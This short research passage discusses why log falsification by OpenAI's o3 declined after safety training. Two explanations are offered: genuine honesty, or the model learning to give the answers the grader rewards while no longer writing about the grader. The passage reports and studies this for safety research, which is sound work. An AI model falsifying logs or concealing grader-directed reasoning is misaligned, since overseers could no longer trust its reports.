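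Log falsification may have fallen because safety training made o3 more honest, or because o3 learned to give the answer that safety training rewards and to stop writing about the grader. OpenAI says it cannot yet tell which. One way to find out would be to change the released model's beliefs about its grader, as Højmark and colleagues did with the earlier versions.
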